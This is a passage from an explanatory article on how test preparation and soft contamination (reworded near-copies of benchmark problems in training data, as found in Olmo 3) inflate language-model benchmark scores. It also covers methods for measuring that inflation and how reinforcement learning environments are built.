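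They object to comparing models that have prepared to different degrees. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt asks whether one would rather have a worse student who prepared well for an exam or a better student who didn't. Anyone who prefers the better student has to adjust for preparation.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) takes a stricter view, classifying the deliberate inclusion of benchmark datasets in training as manipulation of the ranking. That definition is narrower than training on the test task, since a developer who adds general instruction data isn't targeting a particular benchmark. NVIDIA's questions come much closer to meeting it because they were derived from particular benchmarks' training splits. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, suggests that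 tailoring training data to benchmark performance can also reduce more general modeling ability.

### Fifty-six models at equal compute

The 56 base models in the study have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split them into older and newer models at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention these practices. They estimated each model's pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations, as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. By this estimate, Llama 2 70B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, used about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. The newer Llama 3 8B is much smaller but trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it used nearly as many, about 7.2 × 10²³.

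They then fitted the scores to

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

where

- *A* is the model's accuracy;
- *C* is its pretraining compute;
- *c* is the point on the log scale at which models start to do better than guessing (below it, the first term is zero);
- *α* is the accuracy gained per unit of log compute beyond that point;
- *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others;
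- *θ* is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute;
- *r* is the score from random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and about zero on GSM8K, where the model has to produce a number.

The lead, *θ*, was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from the training sets of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 math problems with solutions. Afterwards, the lead was about half a point on each test and not statistically significant. Older models had gained much more from the practice, and some had scored no better than random guessing before it.

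After fine-tuning, models trained with more compute still scored higher, and the regression accounted for 99% of the variation in adjusted MMLU scores. But their ranking changed considerably. On GSM8K the average model moved 7.7 places, and one moved 21. The researchers got similar results when they shifted the dividing date by two months in either direction, and when they repeated the experiment with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

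The researchers also tried to recreate the gap between newer and older models using only older ones, by fine-tuning a copy of each on the practice material and comparing it with the original. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. Further fine-tuning of both groups removed the difference. A classifier given only a model's compute and GSM8K score could also tell newer models from older ones 74% of the time. After the older models were fine-tuned on the practice material, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to guessing.

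This experiment shows that preparation is enough to produce a lead of the observed size. It doesn't prove that preparation produced the newer models' lead, because their developers changed many other things at the same time.

### What the adjustment removes

Suppose three models with equal compute take a test of 100 questions, each with four lettered options. Model A is older and has learned the facts needed for 40 questions, but it can pick the correct letter for only half of them. It gets those 20 right and guesses on the other 80, which adds another 20 on average. Model B is newer and has learned the same facts, and it can pick the correct letter for all 40. Model C is older and has the same trouble with letters as A, but it was trained on better text and has learned the facts needed for 56 questions. Fine-tuning then teaches all three models the test format but no new facts.

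| Model | Answers known | Score before fine-tuning | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (older) | 40 | 20 + 80/4 = 40 | 40 + 60/4 = 55 |
| B (newer) | 40 | 40 + 60/4 = 55 | 40 + 60/4 = 55 |
| C (older, better text) | 56 | 28 + 72/4 = 46 | 56 + 44/4 = 67 |

Before the adjustment, B leads A by 15 points and C by 9. Afterwards, A and B are tied, and C leads both by 12. The adjustment removes B's advantage in handling the format and reveals C's advantage in knowledge.

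All of this depends on fine-tuning teaching only the format. If the practice questions also taught A facts that B already knew, the adjustment would hide a real difference between them.

### Knowing the answer and choosing the letter

For multiple-choice tests, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues have good evidence that the assumption roughly holds. A benchmark can present a question in cloze form, in which the model never sees lettered options. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and takes the most probable one as its choice. Researchers normally run HellaSwag and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, in this form. The newer models had no significant lead on either.

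The researchers then presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU. The newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag, and fine-tuning on the MMLU practice questions removed both leads. When the researchers instead put the MMLU questions in cloze form, the newer models' lead shrank from about 7 points to less than one. The newer models were better at picking letters but did not clearly have more knowledge. Leaked test questions would not readily explain why the leads depended on the format, because a model that had memorized an answer should also assign it a high probability in cloze form.

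Models seem to learn to complete statements and to answer multiple-choice questions as separate skills. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked a model through training and found that it became competent at completing factual statements after 70,000 steps but at multiple choice only after 99,000. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores level off much earlier on cloze questions than on those with lettered options. Gamayun's developers wrote synthetic multiple-choice questions using only content already in the pretraining data, so the questions could teach the format without adding new facts.

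The case is weaker for mathematics. The study has no cloze version of GSM8K, and training on 600,000 worked problems teaches a model arithmetic and problem-solving as well as the expected answer format. An older model that catches up after that much practice may have learned mathematics that the newer models learned during pretraining, and most users would count that as ability. The estimate for GSM8K is also less precise than the one for MMLU. In a second version of the analysis, the remaining lead on GSM8K was zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, compared with 0.9 for MMLU, so the result is still compatible with a real lead of about six points.

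Some gaps also remained significant after the adjustment. On MMLU-Pro the lead fell only from 3.6 to 2.4 points, and on the hardest problems of MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, from 1.6 to 1.3. The researchers suspect their practice material was a poor match for MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options, because most of the practice questions had four. When they cut MMLU-Pro to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. They ran no such check for MATH, so the newer models may simply have been better at hard mathematics.

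Even so, the adjustment removes most of the large improvement since November 2023 in the best score available at each level of compute. The improvement that remains is only a fifth to a sixth as large, so preparation of this kind may also inflate estimates of algorithmic progress.

### Rankings after equal preparation

If unequal preparation distorts scores, equal preparation should make model rankings more consistent across benchmarks. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with practice questions. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models, and ranked the results.

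Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs that they put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs instead of 76%, ignoring ties. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest changes came on tests that had seemed like outliers. For NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without giving answer options, average agreement with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

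Greater agreement doesn't necessarily make the rankings more accurate, because fine-tuning could have erased real differences in what the models were good at, leaving only size and training compute to determine the order. Consistent with this, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, up from 70%, and it rose with compute. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so many comparisons were between a large model and a very small one. Ranking models of similar size would be a harder test.

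Zhang and colleagues have a good reply to part of this worry. They measured perplexity, which test practice should barely affect, on text from 2025, published after all the models were released. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning well, with an average τ of 0.78. The rankings after fine-tuning therefore match something already present in the base models. Perplexity predicted the rankings less well for instruction-tuned models, for which τ was 0.51.

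### What users get

People who use a chatbot get the model as shipped and can't give it 100,000 practice questions first. Zhang and colleagues accept this and recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use. They call what a model can reach after preparation its "potential". Potential matters to a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records, and to a researcher who wants to know whether a new training method produced more ability. For a user who wants correct answers now, the unadjusted score is more useful, provided the test resembles the work. Skill at picking multiple-choice letters has little use outside exams, but solving math problems on request is useful however the model learned to do it.

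*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) tested small models on diagnosing patients from their records. Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 21.9%, worse than guessing, and reached 42.3% after preparation. The first score understates what the model can learn to do, but it is the accuracy a clinic would have got without fine-tuning.

### Reasoning models and the frontier

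The newest of the original 56 models date from June 2024, before developers began releasing models that learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Wang and Heckel extended the adjustment to small open models of this kind. They found that ordinary fine-tuning prepared them unreliably, since one model's score on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the practice data. Their alternative starts with reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. The model then practices on the benchmark's questions without the answers, and training rewards it for giving the majority answer among its attempts.

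Before this adjustment, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, though one model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning came from familiarity with the task.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The adjustment is itself reinforcement learning on math problems, so it makes the base model much like the models it is compared with. The result suggests that the base model could learn the skill quickly, not that it already had it. Practicing on the test questions probably didn't inflate the scores, which were nearly identical when the researchers trained on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half. A more serious problem is that the 27-point lead comes from scores in other papers, while the adjusted scores come from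 new runs that limited answers to 3,072 tokens. In a similar comparison with a small Llama model, the fine-tuned version's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3% after the adjustment, which may partly reflect the change of settings.

Nobody has run the adjustment on the leading commercial models, which outsiders often can't fine-tune and whose training compute is usually secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers an indirect check by comparing ability estimates based on benchmarks that leading developers report with estimates based on benchmarks that they don't. The difference was small and not statistically significant. This is some evidence against heavy optimization for particular tests, but it doesn't rule out general practice at answering exam questions, which would raise both sets of scores.

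This kind of preparation also seems to stop helping eventually. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA generated 3.5 million new questions from the same MMLU practice set that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had used. It tried them on a smaller model that had already trained on nearly 25 trillion tokens, and the MMLU score rose only from 77.2% to 77.5%. NVIDIA's other trial produced an 11-point gain on GPQA, but that model had started close to the guessing rate. The best GPQA Diamond scores rose about 66 points from GPT-3.5's level over three years. Even if all 11 points came from familiarity with the format, an effect of that size would account for about a sixth of that rise.

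## Synthetic data that resembles the test questions

NVIDIA's practice questions were new, but they imitated the structure and difficulty of benchmark questions. Training data can resemble a test more closely by restating its problems in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call such a restated problem a semantic duplicate and training on it soft contamination. They found semantic duplicates of most problems in two coding benchmarks, in training data that the developers had already filtered for test questions.

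### One problem in two wordings

The first problem below is a test item from a benchmark built on CodeForces, a site that runs programming contests. The second comes from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2.

| | Test problem | Training problem |
|---|---|---|
| Given | A permutation *p* of the numbers 1 to *n* | Chef's array *A* of *N* positive integers |
| Task | Count the pairs of positions *i* < *j* for which *pᵢ* × *pⱼ* is divisible by *i* × *j* | Count the pairs of positions *i* < *j* for which *Aᵢ* × *Aⱼ* is divisible by *i* × *j* |
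| Longest list | 500,000 | 100,000 |

For the list 3, 1, 2, the answer to both problems is 1. The first and third numbers multiply to 6, which is divisible by the product of their positions, 1 × 3, and the other two pairs don't meet this condition. A permutation is one kind of array, so a program that solves the training problem also solves the test problem if it is fast enough. Speed may matter here because the contest had an easy and a hard version of this problem that differed only in the length of the list, and the test item is the hard one.

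### How near-copies arise

Such a pair can arise without anyone copying a test, because some problems are so basic that people and models keep reinventing them. MBPP, a benchmark of Python tasks for beginners, includes a task to write a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and Olmo 3's pretraining text contains the same formula in another programming language. An earlier draft of the paper *soft contamination* gives independent reinvention as one source of duplicates.

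A model asked to write a new contest problem may also return one from its own training data with a few changes. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data includes a CodeForces problem about Alice and Bob taking turns to eat cakes, reworded but with the same names, rules and limits. The attached solution ends with an offer of "a version with full test case handling", so a chatbot almost certainly wrote the solution.

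Sometimes the developer shows the generator a test item. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster reinforcement learning, points out that this happened with SWE-smith, a collection of synthetic software-repair tasks. Its creators gave the generator a problem statement from SWE-bench Verified as a style example. Checking that the two collections use different software projects wouldn't reveal this.

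Researchers have known about near-copies since at least 2023, when *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* reported them in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. Using GPT-4 to compare test items with their closest matches, the researchers found rephrased versions of 21 HumanEval problems, or 12.8% of that benchmark. They also found 79 rephrased test problems in the training split of MATH, so near-copies occur outside synthetic data too. Synthetic data spreads them further, though, because developers reuse it, as they did when they trained several well-known models on CodeAlpaca.

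A model can gain knowledge of a test even when its own training data contains no version of that test. *Data Laundering* (2024) demonstrated this with distillation, in which a student model trains on a teacher model's outputs. The teacher had been trained on the benchmark but produced its outputs on a different dataset, and the student still did better on the benchmark. Results with an artificial intermediate dataset suggested that the dataset's format might be enough to pass on the knowledge, even without meaningful content. This was a deliberate demonstration with small BERT and GPT-2 models, some only two layers deep, so it doesn't show that distillation explains any commercial model's score. But a developer who distills from another company's model usually can't find out which tests were in the teacher's training data.

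### Why filters miss them

Most developers look for test questions in training data by matching strings. An *n*-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens, and a typical filter removes a training document if it shares a 13-gram with a test item. The longest run of words that the two divisibility problems share is about eight, in a stock line about the first line of input containing a single integer, so this filter would keep the training problem. It would also miss a paraphrase that changes one word in every 13.

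Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the reports on nine models or model families from seven developers, including GPT-4, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the reports name is a form of string matching, and the *n*-grams range from 10 to 20 units. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentions a check based on meaning, and it gives no details. Olmo 3's developers worked hard to filter out duplicates, using a method that first looks for shared 13-grams, but many semantic duplicates remained in the training data.

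Filters based on meaning are possible. The researchers trained two open models to recognize duplicates, using labels from a stronger model. On validation data, the CodeForces classifier caught 107 of 128 duplicates and wrongly flagged 3 of 384 other items. If 4 in 10,000 training items were duplicates, that error rate would produce more than 20 false alarms for each duplicate caught. A developer could probably accept this, since the false alarms would remove less than 1% of the data. The compute needed to run a 20-billion-parameter classifier over trillions of tokens would be a bigger problem, unless a less compute-intensive search first picked out likely duplicates.

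Removing every duplicate of a basic test may not be desirable. A developer who removed everything resembling MBPP from a training set would lose exercises such as computing the volume of a sphere or picking out the even numbers in a list, along with much of the rest of a first programming course.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Olmo 3 is one of the few capable models whose developers publish all of its training data, which is why Spiesberger and colleagues chose it. They took a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the data used to turn the base model into an assistant, including about 2 million example answers and 169,000 reinforcement learning prompts. An embedding model converted each text into a long list of numbers, or vector, that represents its meaning. The researchers then measured how close each training text was to each test item by cosine similarity:

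cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* and *b* are the two vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Below about 0.35, almost none of the pairs were duplicates. Above 0.8, between 60% and 85% were. Because closeness alone doesn't settle the matter, Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged the closest candidates, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs that it flagged.

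Every MBPP problem and about 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. The closest training text was a duplicate for 90% of MBPP problems and 28% of CodeForces problems, and the CodeForces figure rose as the researchers looked at more candidates. Easier contest problems were more likely to have duplicates than harder ones.

These percentages depend on what counts as a duplicate. The researchers sorted 2,350 of the pairs by type:

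| Relation of the training item to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Same algorithm, different problem statement | 63.2% | 42.9% |
| More general problem that includes the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Same problem, reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Other, such as a different programming language | 3.5% | 13.0% |

The most common type of resemblance is also the loosest. One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training item is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, but seeing this takes some thought. A model that makes this connection has applied a known method to a new problem, which is much of what people mean by ability.

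A duplicate can also come with an incorrect solution. The program attached to the reworded cake problem returns 2 for five cakes with values from 1 to 5, but the explanation beside it correctly gives 3. The judging model's instructions for MBPP were to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

The judge was fairly reliable. On CodeForces pairs that people had labeled, its mistakes were mostly missed duplicates. On MBPP it classified 4.5% of unrelated pairs as duplicates, and at that rate a search through 100 candidates would usually produce at least one false match. The second check should have caught many of these, and false matches can't explain the 90% of problems whose closest match was a duplicate. So the claim that every MBPP problem has a duplicate is less certain than the claim that nearly all do.

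The search also found exact copies. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of grid puzzles in which clues determine facts such as who lives in which house and owns which pet. For puzzles on grids of at least four by four, the share was at least 70%. Olmo's developers had reported a ZebraLogic score for the model.

The effect on that score seems to have been modest. The model scored 18% after fine-tuning on example answers, 28.4% after training on preferences between answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the final 4.5-point rise to the copied puzzles. They found no copies in the preference data, so the larger rise from preference training probably reflects better reasoning. Reinforcement learning can improve reasoning too, so the copies may not account for all 4.5 points. The model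 didn't train on the written solutions during reinforcement learning, which may be why it scored so low even though it had seen half of the test.

### Training on duplicates deliberately

Finding duplicates in training data doesn't show that they raise scores. To test whether they do, the researchers made duplicates of half of a benchmark, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on them, and measured its accuracy on both halves. They also ran a control benchmark for each test.

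The researchers made the duplicates differently for each benchmark. MuSR's murder mysteries come from a program that starts with a tree of facts about two suspects and writes a story around it. The researchers generated new stories from the same trees, sometimes after changing branches that don't affect who committed the murder. For ZebraLogic's puzzles, they reworded the clues, shuffled them, or replaced one category with another, such as colors with shapes. For MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote structurally different solutions, which had to pass the tests. Claude also wrote the step-by-step answers for the mysteries and puzzles.

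| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: True Detective) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates, three kinds | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| Similar text, not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6% | 25.1–26.7% |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
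| No fine-tuning | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| Reworded clues | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Shuffled, substituted and reworded | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| Similar text, not duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| No fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| New Python solutions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
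| Similar text, not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Training on semantic duplicates of half the MuSR items raised accuracy by about 20 points on both that half and the other half. The score on True Detective, another set of detective stories, barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that gains extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. A developer testing on held-out MuSR items would see the same gain and might take it for better reasoning.

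The model gained equally on both halves. If it had memorized particular mysteries, it should have done better on the half it had seen. It seems to have learned how to solve the kind of mystery that MuSR's program writes, and fresh mysteries from the same program might have taught it just as well. If so, the result is an extreme form of training on the test task, and it doesn't show that duplicates help more than other mysteries of the same kind. Claude's solutions probably contributed, since Claude scores 91.6% on these mysteries. When the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote the solutions, Olmo 3 reached only 81% to 83%.

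True Detective is a poor control for this experiment. Olmo 3 scored close to the guessing rate on it before and after fine-tuning, so the stories may have been too hard to show a modest improvement in reasoning. The researchers accept that an unchanged control score is only weak evidence against transfer, and they recommend controls on which the model starts well above chance.

The ZebraLogic results don't fit the simple account that near-copies inflate scores. Rewording the clues made almost no difference, and combining all three changes lowered accuracy by about nine points. Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that the combined changes moved the puzzles and Claude's reasoning too far from the originals. Training on similar puzzles that weren't duplicates lowered accuracy by 14 points, so fine-tuning of any sort may have disturbed what the model had learned. The half treated as unseen wasn't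 really unseen either, because about half of ZebraLogic was already in Olmo 3's training data.

The MBPP result is evidence against shallow generalization. Training on new solutions to MBPP problems raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by 11.7 points, from 55.3% to 67.0%, compared with 7.2 points on the unseen half of MBPP. The HumanEval gain is also better supported: assuming the runs are independent, it is about 2.2 times its standard error, while the gain on unseen MBPP problems is only about 1.5 times its standard error. Training on exact copies raised accuracy on the copied problems by 16.6 points, but it hardly helped on the unseen ones and lowered the HumanEval score.

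The earlier draft suggests that the new solutions were varied enough to require some generalization. This is plausible because they had the qualities of good synthetic data. A strong model wrote them, it was instructed to take a different approach each time, and a program checked the results. Training on these solutions therefore contaminated MBPP, but it also taught programming skills that were useful on HumanEval.

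### Duplicates at a realistic rate

Those experiments trained the model almost entirely on duplicates, which make up only a small part of a real training set. Spiesberger and colleagues took the 0.1% of training texts closest to each MBPP item and found that 40% of them were semantic duplicates, which amounts to 4 duplicates per 10,000 training texts for each test item.

They then applied this rate to MuSR, which has no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. In a third version, the 500 replacements were exact copies. The table gives accuracy after ten passes through the data.

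| Model | Mysteries | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Unseen | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Unseen | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Unseen | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

On unseen mysteries, semantic duplicates added 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3 and 11.4 for Qwen3.5, all statistically significant gains. The earlier draft reported gains of 13 to 19 points. The Qwen models memorized the exact copies almost perfectly, yet those copies helped them on unseen mysteries about as much as the semantic duplicates did. Testing on new items from the same benchmark would therefore reveal the memorization, but the scores would still include a gain of 7 to 12 points from the contamination.

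Olmo 3's gain is the least certain of the three. After five passes, the duplicates had made no difference on unseen mysteries. By the tenth, the model trained without duplicates had fallen from 57.4% to 51.0%, which widened the gap. Compared with the earlier 57.4%, the advantage from duplicates was 5 points. All three models also started near 50%, the guessing rate with two suspects, so they had plenty of room to improve. The ordinary examples alone raised the two Qwen models' scores by about 8 points.

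Whether the rate is realistic depends on the benchmark. MBPP has 257 test problems. If each had 4 duplicates per 10,000 training examples, about a tenth of all training examples would duplicate some MBPP problem, unless many examples match several problems at once. That seems high, although the researchers consider their estimate conservative. CodeForces problems have far fewer duplicates, typically a few each in the data the researchers searched. The gains of 10 to 11 points therefore show what could happen to a new benchmark if its problems became as common in training data as beginners' Python exercises. Training also made ten passes through the data, so each copied mystery appeared 40 times in some form.

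The amount of soft contamination in frontier models' training data is unknown. Spiesberger and colleagues expect it to be higher than in Olmo 3's, because commercial training sets are larger and companies now rephrase text on purpose. Their search also left out most of the pretraining data and the synthetic environments that developers use for reinforcement learning. But they measured the effect on scores only in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a larger model might gain less from duplicates if it could already solve the problems.

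### Measuring the inflation

In *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*, a paper for the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues trained models of several sizes on synthetic data that resembled a benchmark but contained none of its test items. They compared these with models trained directly on the test set. Training on data that resembles a benchmark is often called benchmaxxing. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchleaking" only for cases in which a benchmark's own test items enter the training data.

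To compare the two, Thankaraj and colleagues defined an Inflation Score. It uses a held-out set that tests the same capability as the benchmark, and measures how much the added data widens the gap between the two scores:

*I* = (*b*₁ − *h*₁) − (*b*₀ − *h*₀)

where *b* is accuracy on the benchmark, *h* is accuracy on the held-out set, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the added data. Some invented numbers show how it works:

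| Added training data (invented example) | Benchmark | Held-out set | Gap | Inflation Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 48 | 2 | – |
| Better general data | 62 | 60 | 2 | 0 |
| Data resembling the benchmark | 70 | 55 | 15 | 13 |
| The test items themselves | 71 | 55 | 16 | 14 |

Training on data that resembles the benchmark raises the benchmark score by 20 points. The held-out score rises by only 7 points, so the other 13 are inflation. Subtracting the original gap between the two scores matters because one set may be harder than the other.

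In experiments, Thankaraj and colleagues found that training on data resembling a benchmark could inflate a model's score on it as much as training on the test set did. If that holds for larger models, keeping the exact test questions out of training is not enough to prevent inflated scores.

The Inflation Score depends heavily on the choice of held-out set. In the MuSR experiment with exact copies as the added data, the score is 0.6 points when the held-out set is the unseen mysteries and 22.5 when it is True Detective. The first figure leaves out the shallow generalization entirely, and the second may exaggerate it because True Detective was too hard for the model. For the new MBPP solutions, with HumanEval as the held-out set, the score is minus 3 because the HumanEval score rose more than the benchmark score.

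Thankaraj and colleagues also built a transfer test, Factory-GSM, which changes the setting of grade-school problems from GSM8K but keeps the solution steps the same. In an invented example, the original problem has Maya buying 3 packs of 12 pencils and giving away 8, while the factory version has a machine filling 3 crates with 12 valves each and an inspector rejecting 8. The answer to both is 3 × 12 − 8 = 28, and a model that has learned the arithmetic should get both right. Models trained on data resembling GSM8K did substantially worse on Factory-GSM, which the researchers interpret as a sign of shortcuts tied to the benchmark. Unfamiliar vocabulary could lower any model's score, so the drop is stronger evidence of shortcuts if it is larger than the drop in a model without such training.

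### Finding the data responsible

Text similarity is a poor guide to which training data caused a gain. In Spiesberger and colleagues' experiments, text that was close to the test items but didn't duplicate them gave little or no benefit. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) found that less similar text can also produce gains. The study divided synthetic text from a Qwen model into samples with a cosine similarity above 0.35 to at least one GSM8K problem and samples below 0.35 to all of them, then fine-tuned a separate model on each part. The two models improved on GSM8K at nearly the same pace. A higher benchmark score after training on synthetic data therefore doesn't prove that the data contained near-copies of test questions, though the gain could still reflect practice with the format.

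Thankaraj and colleagues had more success comparing gradients. The gradient of a training item is the list of changes in the model's parameters that would raise its loss on that item fastest, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. After one small step on item *a*, the loss on test item *t* changes by approximately

Δ*L*ₜ ≈ −*η* (*g*ₐ · *g*ₜ)

where *g*ₐ and *g*ₜ are the two gradients and *η* is the size of the step. If the gradients point in similar directions, learning the training item also lowers the loss on the test item, even if the two texts have few words in common. An embedding captures what a text is about, whereas a gradient captures what the model would learn from it.

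Gradient similarity detected specialization on a benchmark better than embeddings did, but not perfectly. It also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. Another limitation is that a useful arithmetic lesson should also push the parameters in a direction that helps on GSM8K. Thankaraj and colleagues recommend checking whether such signals concentrate around one benchmark, which would be harder to explain by general teaching.

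They also audited 46 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found patterns similar to those in their experiments. The audit extends the evidence beyond models that researchers had trained to show the effect, but it is less conclusive about the cause because most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data.

### Whether covering the common tasks is enough

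Soft contamination matters most when benchmarks are meant to measure how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. Developers may instead aim for usefulness, and a model trained on all the tasks people commonly bring to it can be useful even if it generalizes poorly beyond them. For example, a programmer who needs to flatten a nested list can get the same help from a model that has seen the problem before.

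Spiesberger and colleagues call this objection valid and give two replies. First, developers who pursue coverage should say so, because people usually interpret a test score on the assumption that the test items are new to the model. Second, even a model that interpolates perfectly between the examples it has seen may not be equivalent in practice to one that can handle new kinds of problems. They also warn against reading their paper as a debunking of AI's abilities, since they see benchmark gains as a mix of shallow and real improvement.

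In their own experiments, practice on MBPP also improved scores on HumanEval, which also consists of short Python problems, so a model trained thoroughly on basic programming would probably serve programmers well. Practice on MuSR's mysteries produced no measurable improvement on another set of detective stories, at least in Olmo 3. A buyer who hoped to use that model on real case files would learn little from its MuSR score.

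## Reinforcement learning on constructed tasks

In the contamination experiments, models learned by imitating written solutions. Reinforcement learning needs only tasks and a grader, but the developer still chooses the tasks. If those tasks resemble the benchmarks, scores can rise faster than ability even when no training task duplicates a test item.

### How an environment works

A reinforcement learning environment consists of a prompt that states the task, a setting in which the model works, and a grader that scores the result. *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, by the environment vendor Mechanize, explains that a benchmark has the same three parts. One of Mechanize's own tests gives a model 24 hours to write software that imitates the Game Boy Advance, an old Nintendo console. The same game and button presses always produce the same pictures on the real console, so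 a program can check the imitation frame by frame. The task is a test when researchers only read the score, and it becomes a training environment when an algorithm uses the score to adjust the model's parameters.

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm gives each attempt an advantage:

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

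where *r* is the attempt's reward, and *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose two of eight attempts at a math problem are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the right attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training then makes every step of the two right attempts more likely and every step of the other six less likely, including any good steps in a failed attempt. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

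The method therefore needs a dependable grader and tasks that the model can solve some of the time. Mathematics and programming provide both. A simple rule can check a numerical answer against the answer key, and software projects often come with their own tests. Developers used to scrape public projects for tasks as simple as raising the maximum length of a password from eight characters to 16. According to Mechanize, such tasks are now too easy for models, and newer tasks have to leave more for the model to work out.

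Most other work is harder to turn into an environment. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the written record of most jobs consists of descriptions and advice, not the steps of the work. A developer can find plenty of text about raising money for a company, but no collection of attempts with a grader to score them.

### Who supplies the tasks

Laboratories build some environments themselves and get others from contractors. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies whose environments teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel also quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who writes that billions of dollars go to PhDs, doctors and other experts for questions and examples of reasoning. Reed cites an account by Mechanize in which one engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes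 a single failure seen in a leading model.

Laboratories want many environments and spend less on each than on a good evaluation task. Mechanize's staff explain that a training run typically uses each task only a couple of times, because too little variety leads to poor generalization. A trusted evaluation, by contrast, may run on hundreds of unreleased versions of a model. Its scores then influence training, as they do in the choice of data mixtures, even when the model is not trained on the test items.

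### Sutskever's two students

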